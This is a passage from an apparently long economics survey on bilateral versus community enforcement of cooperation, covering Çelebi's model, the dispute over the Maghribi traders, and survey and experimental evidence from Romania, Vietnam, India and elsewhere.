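Small communities add nothing for the same reason. In a community of four, each member has three partners inside. A member who wanted five partners would need two outsiders and would refuse them both when they asked. If B* is 4, nobody in a community can have more than four partners unless it has at least six members.

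The result also depends on outside dealings staying private. If Alice's community punished her for turning Olaf away, she would help him. Olaf's community would also have to punish him for turning her away, since he has too many partners to value her much either.

### When an outsider offers something else

When favors are monopolistic, nobody in Alice's community can replace an outsider. A link is worth the same to her whether she has nine other partners or none, so being in the community gives her no new reason to refuse an outsider's request. Çelebi concludes that ties to outsiders can then last regardless of the community's size.

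If all pairs are alike, however, community and bilateral enforcement are never both useful at the same time. Pairs can cooperate without a community above the bilateral threshold, and ties to outsiders fail below it whether or not a community exists.

Bilateral and multilateral enforcement are both useful when some pairs interact more often than others. Suppose, as in the example of the two hamlets, that δ is 0.96 and a favor is worth 5 and costs 1. Alice has nine partners in her community, and each asks her for help at a rate of 0.008. Each of these links is worth 0.77, less than the cost of a favor, so bilateral enforcement can't sustain them. The community can, because she would lose all nine if she refused one of them. She also deals with an outsider at a rate of 0.012, and that link is worth 1.15, enough to last without the community's help. Crowding out is therefore most likely when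 outsiders offer the same things as members.

### Paying for courts or for gossip

Çelebi also asks which kind of enforcement a group would choose when some kinds are costly. Bilateral enforcement is free. In a community, each member pays κ per period for each fellow member, to cover the effort of staying in touch and passing on news. With courts, each player pays C(γ) per period for a system that imposes a penalty γ on anyone who refuses a favor. C(γ) rises at an increasing rate with γ and grows without limit as γ approaches the cost of the favor.

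The table compares them in the same example, but with δ = 0.97 instead of 0.95 and no fine unless the players pay for courts. For illustration, courts cost each player 0.02γ/(1.5 − γ). In each case, the group chooses the best penalty or community size.

| Enforcement | Partners per player | Payoff per period after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral only | 2 | 0.137 |
| Bilateral with courts (γ = 0.974, cost 0.037) | 6 | 0.243 |
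| Community, κ = 0.005 | 13 | 0.294 |
| Community, κ = 0.02 | 6 | 0.160 |
| Community, κ = 0.03 | 5 | 0.105 |

A community does better than bilateral enforcement alone if κ is at most about 0.024, and better than courts if κ is at most about 0.0096. Çelebi's Proposition 9 shows that two such cutoffs always exist, and that a worthwhile community always has more than B* members, because members of a smaller one could have the same partners through bilateral enforcement alone.

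Courts complement bilateral enforcement and, by the logic of Proposition 8, make communities less necessary and less closed. In the table, courts raise B* from 2 to 6, so a community of seven adds nothing, and a member with five partners inside the community can add an outsider as a partner.

In an appendix, Çelebi lets the whole population share the total cost of the courts and concludes that courts beat both alternatives in a large enough society. That conclusion is too strong because the proof assumes that low-cost courts bring everyone close to the payoff of a player who always finds help, which is 0.38 per period here. A penalty smaller than the cost of a favor cannot make people keep partners they would rather drop, and with these numbers they would rather drop the eleventh. Even free courts therefore yield at most 0.339. A community can make its members keep more partners. If κ is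 0.001, the best community gives each member 20 partners and a payoff of 0.356 after costs, however large the society around it.

### Enforcers who need a reason to punish

In Çelebi's model, courts cost money but always do their job. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2018), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, don't assume that enforcers always do theirs. In their model, some people produce and others, the enforcers, specialize in punishing. Producers choose how much to contribute, and each contribution benefits everyone else, including the enforcers. Enforcers can then hurt a producer who contributed too little, but this takes effort. They do it only because all producers would stop contributing if they didn't.

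Suppose four producers each give a single enforcer a benefit of 1 per period, and δ is 0.8. The enforcer's future benefits are worth 4 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 16, so the enforcer will spend up to 16 on punishing a cheat. Suppose the producers also respond to cheating by withholding all contributions in the next period. This takes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from the enforcer's future benefits, so the enforcer will spend no more than 12.8.

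Whether the community's response strengthens deterrence depends on how effectively enforcers punish. Suppose that losing one period of cooperation lowers the cheat's payoff by 1.2. If each unit of the enforcer's effort hurts the cheat by 1, the response adds 1.2 to the total punishment but reduces the enforcer's part of it by 3.2, so deterrence weakens. If each unit hurts the cheat by only 0.25, the response still adds 1.2 but reduces the enforcer's part by just 0.8, so deterrence improves.

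Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that if enforcers are effective enough, it is best for them to punish a cheat once, as harshly as they are willing to, and for everyone then to go back to cooperating. If enforcers are less effective, the community should help by targeting the cheat, who might have to contribute more than others in the next period or, where possible, lose access to what others contribute.

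The community still has a role when enforcers are effective, because its threat to stop cooperating gives them a reason to punish. This arrangement is less fragile than contagion. If producers sometimes fail to contribute by accident, cooperation collapses only if an enforcer also fails to respond. The advantage over contagion remains even if people observe only their own meetings, as long as enforcers are effective enough or players patient enough.

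### Two groups of medieval traders

Çelebi's main historical example for both propositions comes from Greif (1989), *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*. The Maghribi traders were eleventh-century Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean. They relied on agents abroad to receive and sell their goods, and an agent could steal the goods or lie about the price. Greif used the traders' letters, which survived in the Geniza, a store of discarded papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. He concluded that the traders formed a coalition whose members shared news about agents and refused to hire one who had cheated any of them.

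Greif (2012) explains in *The Maghribi traders* why merchants would join the boycott of an agent who had never harmed them. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an agent can steal goods worth 10, δ is 0.9, and a fifth of all jobs end each period for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct. An agent with a good name finds a new merchant immediately, but nobody expects to hire a known cheat again.

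An agent with a good name stays honest for a wage of 1 per period, because a lifetime of such wages is worth 10. A known cheat who found work would expect to lose it within a few periods and never find another job, so keeping that agent honest would take a wage of 2.8. Merchants therefore avoid known cheats to save money, and no one has to punish a merchant who hires one. If merchants expected others to ignore past cheating, a known cheat would have the same job prospects as anyone else and would cost no more to hire. Greif calls the first set of expectations collectivist and the second individualist.

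Greif argues that twelfth-century Genoese traders held individualist expectations. A cheated merchant dropped the agent, but other merchants did not, so the Genoese also needed courts. Tens of thousands of their notarized agency contracts survive, some co-signed by wives so that their property could serve as collateral. Later, Italian merchants formed family firms that employed agents permanently, which gave an agent more to lose by cheating one employer. The Maghribis kept their accounts separate even within families, since an agent who cheated already stood to lose the whole group's business.

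The two groups also differed in how much they dealt with outsiders. Muslims made up about 2 percent of the Maghribis' agents in Greif's sample. In Genoa, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18 percent of what went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164, and in the early 1190s a third of the people in the city's long-distance trade came from elsewhere. These figures measure different things, but the gap is large.

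Çelebi argues that the Maghribis had few outside ties because ties within the community crowded them out. Each trader already had so many partners that dealing honestly with one more was not worthwhile. Greif (2012) attributes the small number of outside ties to the outsiders, who had less to lose by cheating because they did not expect other Maghribis to hire them. Only Çelebi's explanation requires that agents can replace one another.

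Çelebi also uses Proposition 9 to explain why the two groups chose differently. The Maghribis were a small group with a common language and religion, so they could share news easily (a low κ). The Genoese lived in a larger society, where sharing news was harder.

### The dispute over the evidence

Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject Greif's account. They find no example that shows a coalition existed. In their view, the Maghribis enforced agency agreements through courts as well as reputation, much as European merchants did. Some traders belonged to a web of trusted associates, but it had no clear membership and did not exclude others.

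Greif replies that everyone agrees the Maghribis used courts, and that the disagreement is about whether courts kept agents honest. He counts at most four court disputes between Maghribis over agents in all the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite. In one collection of 745 documents, at most six are court papers that may concern such disputes. By contrast, there are 13 cases over the estates of agents who died abroad, which had to go to court by law, even though a merchant hired many agents and left only one estate. About three quarters of agency relationships were unpaid exchanges of services between "formal friends", the arrangement that gave a merchant the least legal protection.

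These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the Geniza underrepresents lawsuits, because people deposited papers in Hebrew script, which might contain the name of God, while Muslim courts wrote in Arabic. Greif points out that the Geniza holds many Arabic papers and that Jews took most civil cases to Jewish courts. He also concedes that the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of a court's importance, since an effective court deters cheating and so hears few cases. The Maghribis' choice of formal friendship is better evidence, because they could have used contracts that offered more protection.

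The evidence for boycotts consists mainly of a few letters. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling from a Maghribi elder. Greif reads a letter by Abūn as showing that merchants as far away as Sicily then cut ties with him. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the letter shows a reprimand from only 315 miles away, and that the accusation came up in a court of law, making the damage to Abūn's name secondary. Greif answers that the word they read as "court" means a hall where people gather. In another letter, Abūn also complained that nobody would go into business with him.

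In another case, a merchant accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, an agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Yaḥyā wrote that people "became agitated and hostile" and that those who owed him money withheld it. Edwards and Ogilvie think the arrival of a power of attorney in a separate matter caused the hostility. They add that the withheld debts belonged to the estate of Yaḥyā's father, and that the case shows courts at work. Greif argues that it was all one dispute. The accuser had already gone to court several times without success, and was now threatening to expose Yaḥyā to Jewish communities "in east and west".

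In both cases, people outside a quarrel reacted to it, which purely bilateral enforcement cannot explain. But a few letters cannot show how often this happened or how far such boycotts reached.

Other scholars have mostly agreed with Greif about reputation, though not about every detail. Greif quotes a 2011 paper in which the historian Jessica Goldberg wrote that evidence for reputation "cannot be so easily dismissed as Edwards and Ogilvie suggest." But Goldberg also thinks that Muslim authorities did much to promote trade, and that the traders used "our companions" to mean Arab Jewish traders in general. Phillip Ackerman-Lieberman, another Geniza scholar, agrees that reputation mattered but finds that Jewish law shaped the traders' ideas of good conduct. Greif is a party to the dispute, so he had reason to choose favorable quotations.

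Bernstein (2019), a legal scholar, independently reached a similar conclusion in *Contract Governance in Small World Networks*. The paper uses more than 200 merchant letters to reconstruct a network of tight clusters with bridges between them. Such a network could have supported long-distance trade with little or no use of public courts, even when news was unreliable. This supports Greif's view that reputation could sustain trade, but a chain of clusters, like the web Edwards and Ogilvie describe, may have no clear outer boundary.

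### What is at stake for the theory

If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, Çelebi's proofs still hold but lose their main historical example. Proposition 8 assumes that everybody belongs to one community with a definite membership. If people instead have overlapping circles of associates, some of Alice's partners might learn how she treats an outsider, and she might honor that link for their sake. Proposition 9 would also lose its historical contrast between a group that chose gossip and a group that chose courts.

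Greif's own account doesn't fit Çelebi's three-way comparison perfectly either, because the comparison leaves out communities that have courts. Greif says that Jewish courts made cheating public, helped define what counted as cheating, and settled debt disputes so that traders did not need a costly boycott.

The case is also only a weak test of Proposition 8. Greif checked the references that Edwards and Ogilvie cite and found six to ten Muslim agents and partners among at least 550 associates. Crowding out fits these ties only if the traders involved had few partners, while Greif's explanation fits them whenever an outsider was good enough to be worth the risk.

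Crowding out also requires agents who can replace each other. Two agents in Palermo might have been able to, but an agent in Palermo could not sell pepper in Fustat. If a trader needed an agent in each port, an outsider in a port with no Maghribis would have been hard to replace, so the community would not have crowded out the trader's tie to that outsider.

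## Which kind of enforcement do people and firms rely on?

Researchers can ask today's managers and villagers how they keep their partners honest, which they can't do with eleventh-century merchants. They can also run experiments that control who can punish whom. Surveys are hard to interpret because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. If boycotts are rare, it may be because people don't rely on them or because everybody fears them.

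### What company directors say

*Which mechanisms support the fulfillment of sales agreements?* (Hendley and Murrell, 2003) reports a survey of 254 Romanian companies in 12 cities. In the second quarter of 2001, interviewers visited each company and showed its director descriptions of six ways to make sure that customers and suppliers keep their agreements. The director rated each method from 0 to 10, based on how often the company used it and how well it worked. Hendley and Murrell then rescaled the ratings so that each company's six scores added up to 100.

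| Method | Average rating (0–10) | Average share of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal relationships and trust | 8.3 | 27.3 |
| Each side's own interest in trading with the other again | 8.6 | 28.2 |
| Intervention by other firms or private individuals | 3.8 | 10.9 |
| Paid private enforcement, such as arbitration or security firms | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Help from government officials | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| The legal system | 6.6 | 20.7 |

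A company that relies on its trading partner's interest in future trade is using bilateral enforcement almost exactly as theorists define it. Hendley and Murrell also count personal trust as bilateral, which brings the bilateral share to about 55.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent for other firms and individuals.

Part of that gap arises because two of the questionnaire's six methods were bilateral, so a director who rated all six equally would have given bilateral methods a third of the total. If the two counted as one method with their average score, bilateral dealing would still come first, but by a smaller margin, with about 38 out of 100 against 29 for the legal system and 15 for other firms and individuals.

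The directors' answers probably also separate the two kinds of enforcement less clearly than the survey's questions do. The question about third parties asked whether a company could call on them to intervene. If a company pays its bills because its other suppliers would hear about it otherwise, no outsider intervenes, so its director might well attribute the payment to trust or good business sense.

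Companies that gave third parties a larger share gave the two bilateral methods smaller ones, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.37. This is consistent with the crowding out that Çelebi predicts, but some negative correlation is expected because the shares add up to 100. Six shares with the same spread would have an average correlation of −0.2 even if no method displaced any other in particular. Any crowding out is therefore smaller than the correlations suggest.

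Hendley and Murrell also suspect that researchers overrated networks and criminal enforcers because much of the interest came from "fascinating case studies of highly specific activities." This may be another reason the literature concentrated on third parties, separate from the all-or-nothing prediction.

### Credit without courts

*Private Order under Dysfunctional Public Order* (McMillan and Woodruff, 2000) compares surveys of recently started firms in several countries that were leaving central planning. In Romania, 87 percent of managers said they could use the courts to enforce a contract, compared with only 9 percent in Vietnam. Trade associations did little to replace the courts in Vietnam. Almost half of the Vietnamese firms belonged to one, but only 13 percent of all firms said that their association told them whom to trust, and 6 percent said that it helped with contracts or disputes.

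McMillan and Woodruff conclude that most deals between Vietnamese firms rest on bilateral relationships. In a Stanford Business School press release, McMillan described a manager's reason to be honest as "not that the partner will sue but that he'll stop dealing altogether." The threat was milder than a grim trigger. Another of their papers, *Dispute Prevention without Courts in Vietnam* (1999), reports that firms were often willing to renegotiate after a partner broke an agreement and only occasionally turned to community sanctions.

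But managers also met in teahouses and bars to swap information about customers, which could have added a multilateral threat to the bilateral one. McMillan and Woodruff (1999) tested whether it did in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*. They surveyed 259 private and collective manufacturers, in Hanoi in 1995–96 and in Ho Chi Minh City in 1997, and asked what share of the bill particular customers paid after delivery. This share serves as a measure of trust, because a manufacturer that delivers before it is paid has to rely on the customer to pay later. On average, customers paid 38 percent of the bill after delivery. In 47 percent of relationships they paid nothing afterward, and in 21 percent they paid everything. Several firms said customers commonly paid for one order when the next arrived, so the manufacturer could withhold the next delivery if the customer didn't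 pay.

The analysis covers 224 relationships with customers outside the state sector. Customers paid 10 to 20 percentage points more of the bill after delivery, depending on the controls, if the manufacturer had first heard of them through other manufacturers, suppliers or a business association. The 12 percent of manufacturers who talked to the customer's other suppliers at least once a month also let the customer pay about 19 points more of the bill after delivery. Hearing of a customer through family made no reliable difference.

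Business contacts could be associated with more credit because they tell a manufacturer which customers are reliable, or because they help punish customers who don't pay. McMillan and Woodruff reasoned that information from others matters most at the start, before the manufacturer has its own experience with the customer, whereas the power to punish lasts. They therefore estimated how the extra credit associated with each kind of contact changed as relationships aged.

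| Years of trading | First heard of customer through business contacts | Talks monthly to customer's other suppliers | Visited customer before first sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 points | 23 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 9 | 30 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 28 | 1 |
| 4 | 13 | 19 | 0 |

The effect of an early visit, which can only provide information, disappears, but the effects of business contacts last. McMillan and Woodruff take this as a sign that firms use the contacts to impose sanctions.

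This is the most careful attempt in the field evidence on firms to separate information from punishment, but the result is fragile. None of the changes over time in the table, including the fading of the early visits, is statistically significant even at the 10 percent level. Monthly talks can also bring new information, such as news that a customer has started to pay others late, which is as useful in the fourth year as in the first. Causation may also run the other way, since a manufacturer that has already given a lot of credit has more reason to ask around.

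The same survey asked manufacturers about the credit they received from 243 suppliers, and whether they agreed that if they had a dispute with one supplier, their "other suppliers will surely find out about it." Each step up a three-point scale, from disagreeing to indifferent to agreeing, was associated with about 14 points more credit. This suggests multilateral enforcement, because the manufacturer expects people outside the dispute to learn of it. But the effect fell from 18 points after one year to 8 after four, which by McMillan and Woodruff's reasoning suggests that information accounts for part of it.

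Differences between firms provide a little more evidence. Among manufacturers with at most 50 workers, monthly talks with other suppliers were associated with 31 points more credit. Among larger manufacturers, they were associated with no more credit. A large manufacturer's threat to stop delivering may be strong enough on its own, while a small one's may work better if other suppliers join in. Monthly talks were also associated with 27 points more credit for domestic customers, but only 4 points more for foreign customers, which could be chance. Gossip among Vietnamese suppliers does little harm to a buyer who can order from another country, but local suppliers may also know less about foreign buyers.

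If small firms everywhere depend more on gossip, the Romanian numbers understate how much firms rely on it, because Hendley and Murrell's project left out companies with fewer than 50 employees.

Steer and Sen (2008), in *Informal Institutions in Transition*, surveyed 305 Vietnamese manufacturers between November 2003 and February 2004. They found 111 of the firms that McMillan and Woodruff had interviewed, and 61 agreed to take part again. In 1995, those firms gave credit to 55 percent of their customers, and 16 percent of customers paid the whole bill after delivery. By 2004 the figures were 81 and 45 percent. Firms that failed in between are missing, so some of the increase may come from following only firms that survived.

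By then only about 40 percent of managers thought that the courts could not enforce a contract. Steer and Sen find that firms took more risks if they used relationships and networks, and also if they used written contracts, so the growing role of law did not replace informal enforcement. Their data show more about how partners find each other than about who would punish a cheat, since a friend who recommends a customer may or may not stop dealing with that customer for failing to pay. In 67 percent of relationships the manufacturer had learned about the customer from friends, family or other personal relations, in 17 percent from other enterprises and in 5 percent from a business association.

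### Partners who are easy to replace

The Vietnamese credit data more firmly support one part of the bilateral theory, that customers who can easily buy elsewhere get less credit because they lose little if the manufacturer refuses to deliver. If a manufacturer's most important competitor was in the same neighborhood, its customers received about 13 points less credit, and each similar manufacturer within a kilometer lowered credit by a little under one more point. A nearby competitor normally pushes a seller to offer easier terms, so the drop is probably due to enforcement. The results for credit from suppliers are similar but weaker. Manufacturers who could find a new supplier within a day received 11 points less credit.

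This fits both Çelebi's model of substitutable favors and Kranton's model of regular partners. The data don't show whether the number of a firm's partners stops growing at some bound. In a larger survey that Steer and Sen cite, the share of Vietnamese firms with more than ten customers rose from 54 percent in 1991 to 84 percent in 2002. In Çelebi's model, the bound should rise as legal penalties become more credible, but a growing economy would have brought more customers anyway.

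One study that McMillan and Woodruff review found that farmers in rural Thailand sell rice in impersonal auctions but sell rubber to buyers they have dealt with for years. A buyer can judge rice on the spot, whereas impurities in rubber show up only months later, in processing. Farmers and buyers there appear to form lasting bilateral ties only where they need a way to enforce quality.

Fresh fish wholesalers in the United States also had long-standing ties with buyers, but buyers failed to pay because they could easily find another wholesaler. Neal Workman, an entrepreneur in Portland, Maine, set up a firm named GoFish to collect the debts, then realized that other wholesalers would pay to know who the debtors were. GoFish began selling credit information over the internet, so a buyer who cheated one wholesaler could lose access to the others. In this one case, people added multilateral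 enforcement where bilateral enforcement had proved too weak.

Online ratings, the multilateral punishment that eBay relies on, work well in practice, according to a large literature that Wolitzky cites. But a cheat can leave and come back under a new name. Members can discourage this by making newcomers earn good treatment, for instance by sometimes treating them badly while expecting them to behave well. A new name is then worth less than an old one with a good record, much as new relationships start slowly in Ghosh and Ray's model. However, honest newcomers get a bad deal as well.

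### Favors between managers

Managers within a company often cannot pay each other for help. One division may need engineers from another at short notice, but budgets approved in advance do not cover the payment. Argyres and Zanarone (2026), in *Management Rotation as a Mechanism to Support Favor Exchanges in Organizations*, model two such managers, each of whom helps because the other would otherwise stop helping. If one division usually gives help and the other usually receives it, the giver has little to lose by refusing.

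Argyres and Zanarone propose that companies can solve this by having the managers swap jobs. In the earlier example of a lopsided pair, Bob gained so little that he would help Alice only if δ was at least 0.992. If their roles were assigned at random each period, both would expect the same gain, and a δ of 0.969 would be enough.

The idea came partly from an interview with a contract manager at a Chinese builder of power stations, who said that leaders there change roles every two to three years and that this prevents disputes. In a survey of more than 8,000 companies in 38 countries, 70 percent used some form of job rotation. But companies also rotate people to train them or to learn their strengths, so the figure doesn't show how many do it to keep employees doing each other favors.

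### Favors between friends and neighbors

In the Soviet Union, people used the word *blat* for getting scarce goods and services through personal contacts. Çelebi describes blat as mostly bilateral, with people helping those who had helped them, but a favor that came through an introduction also put the introducer's friendships at stake. The best-known study of blat, by the sociologist Alena Ledeneva, is based on 56 interviews, which are better evidence of how people understood these obligations than of what would have happened to someone who refused.

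Çelebi also uses blat to test the model of rich and poor players from the section on substitutable favors. After the market reforms, the networks of the poor shrank, those of the rich grew, and ties between the two groups broke. The model predicts all three changes if reform made it easier for the rich to provide favors and to pay for them. A simpler explanation for why the networks of the poor shrank is that people who can buy food in a shop no longer need a friend who works there. That wouldn't explain why the networks of the rich grew, though the rich may have begun to trade different favors, such as introductions and contracts.

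People in the Indian villages have few partners, but this doesn't show whether they rely on bilateral or multilateral enforcement, because the cooperation bound B* and social quilts can both produce it. People might also have few partners because each additional friendship is harder to keep up, or because some pairs need each other more often than others.

Jackson and colleagues' finding that most linked villagers have a friend in common is more telling, because social quilts require common friends and bilateral enforcement does not. But people also meet through friends, relatives and next-door neighbors, which produces common friends whether or not anyone punishes anyone.

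By a rough calculation, living close together could account for most of the common friends, even without enforcement. Suppose each villager has four partners. If villagers chose them at random from a village of 900, only about 1 percent of linked pairs would share a friend. If they chose at random from a hamlet of twenty, about 44 percent would, and from a hamlet of ten, about 82 percent. To distinguish proximity from enforcement, one would have to know whether the common friend reacts when one partner lets the other down.

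The Lima study by Karlan and colleagues comes closer. It surveyed two shantytown communities with several hundred residents each. Respondents named up to ten people they spent the most time with in an average week, and the friends they had borrowed money from in the previous year. Karlan and colleagues used the time two people spent together to measure what their friendship was worth to them, then checked who borrowed from whom.

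According to Wolitzky, one study found that indirect links, through a mutual friend, mattered about as much for borrowing as direct links. If only the lender punished a borrower who didn't repay, a mutual friend would make no difference. The study also found that the weakest friendship along a chain largely determines how much the chain matters. Its model predicts this, since a friend who barely knows the lender can guarantee little.

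These results are the best field evidence that third parties back up informal loans between individuals. But a mutual friend might help by telling the lender that the borrower is reliable, rather than by threatening to drop the borrower, and someone who barely knows the lender would be poorly placed to do either. Time together is also an imperfect measure of what a friendship is worth, and people may lend to those they see often because they like them.

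### Experiments

Experimenters can address some of these objections because they control who meets whom and who learns what. In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2009) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that ended at a random time. In some sessions, players kept the same partner throughout a game. In others, they got a new random partner every round, so only the group as a whole could punish a defector. Cooperation became established among fixed partners as they gained experience, but not among players who kept changing partners, even in versions that gave them information about their opponents.

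This is weaker evidence against contagion than it seems, because in Kandori's theory cooperation among strangers is possible under such conditions but not guaranteed. Each player has to believe that the others will defect after meeting a defector and cooperate otherwise, and two people can settle on such expectations much more easily than a room full of strangers can.

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, found that anonymous strangers in groups of four could sustain some cooperation. A group this small also makes cooperation easier to sustain in theory, because defection usually spreads to everyone within two or three rounds. With the payoffs used earlier, contagion deters a first defection once δ reaches about 0.69 in a group of four, compared with about 0.89 in a town of 100. Cooperation was higher when players could see what each identified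 member had done, or could pay to reduce a defector's earnings. Most participants punished selectively, whereas in Kandori's theory a victim defects on everyone.

The two experiments separate the kinds of enforcement more cleanly than any of the surveys. Participants readily used bilateral punishment, and group punishment worked best when it could single out the culprit. However, both experiments had students or similar volunteers play on computers for an hour or two, and neither included gossip, which matters a great deal in Vietnam.

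In western Kenya, Miguel and Gugerty (2005) found that ethnically mixed areas had less school funding and worse-kept wells. School committee minutes in these areas also recorded fewer attempts to pressure parents who hadn't paid. Miguel and Gugerty attribute these patterns to people being able to sanction members of their own group but not outsiders. But school fees fund a joint project, so the pattern provides little evidence about enforcement between pairs. People might also contribute less because they care less about children from other groups.

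To separate these explanations, Habyarimana and colleagues (2007) ran games in Kampala, Uganda, as Wolitzky recounts. Participants decided how much money to give to another person, and they were more generous toward members of their own ethnic group only when the recipient could see who was giving. This fits fear of later consequences better than fondness for one's own group. The results were similar in a prisoner's dilemma in which a third person could punish, which suggests that people may fear consequences from third parties as well as from their partner.

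In another experiment Wolitzky mentions, pairs of Harvard undergraduates with more mutual friends trusted each other more and were more trustworthy. Mutual friends might have made cheating riskier, or these pairs might have had more in common to begin with.

Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy (2018), in *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*, removed part of this ambiguity by choosing partners at random. They ran games for substantial stakes in 34 Indian villages where researchers had already mapped the social networks. Some games forced players to keep their agreements and others did not. Pairs who were close in the network cooperated even without enforcement, whereas distant pairs did not. Without enforcement, people also cooperated more if their partner was more central in the village network.

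Because players were paired at random, these differences cannot come from cooperative people seeking each other out. They show that existing relationships can partly substitute for a contract. But close friends usually have other friends in common, so players might cooperate because of how the friend would react or because of how their mutual friends would. The effect of central partners is also ambiguous. A well-connected partner can tell more people about cheating, which would make the threat multilateral, but that partner's own goodwill is often worth keeping too, which would make it bilateral.
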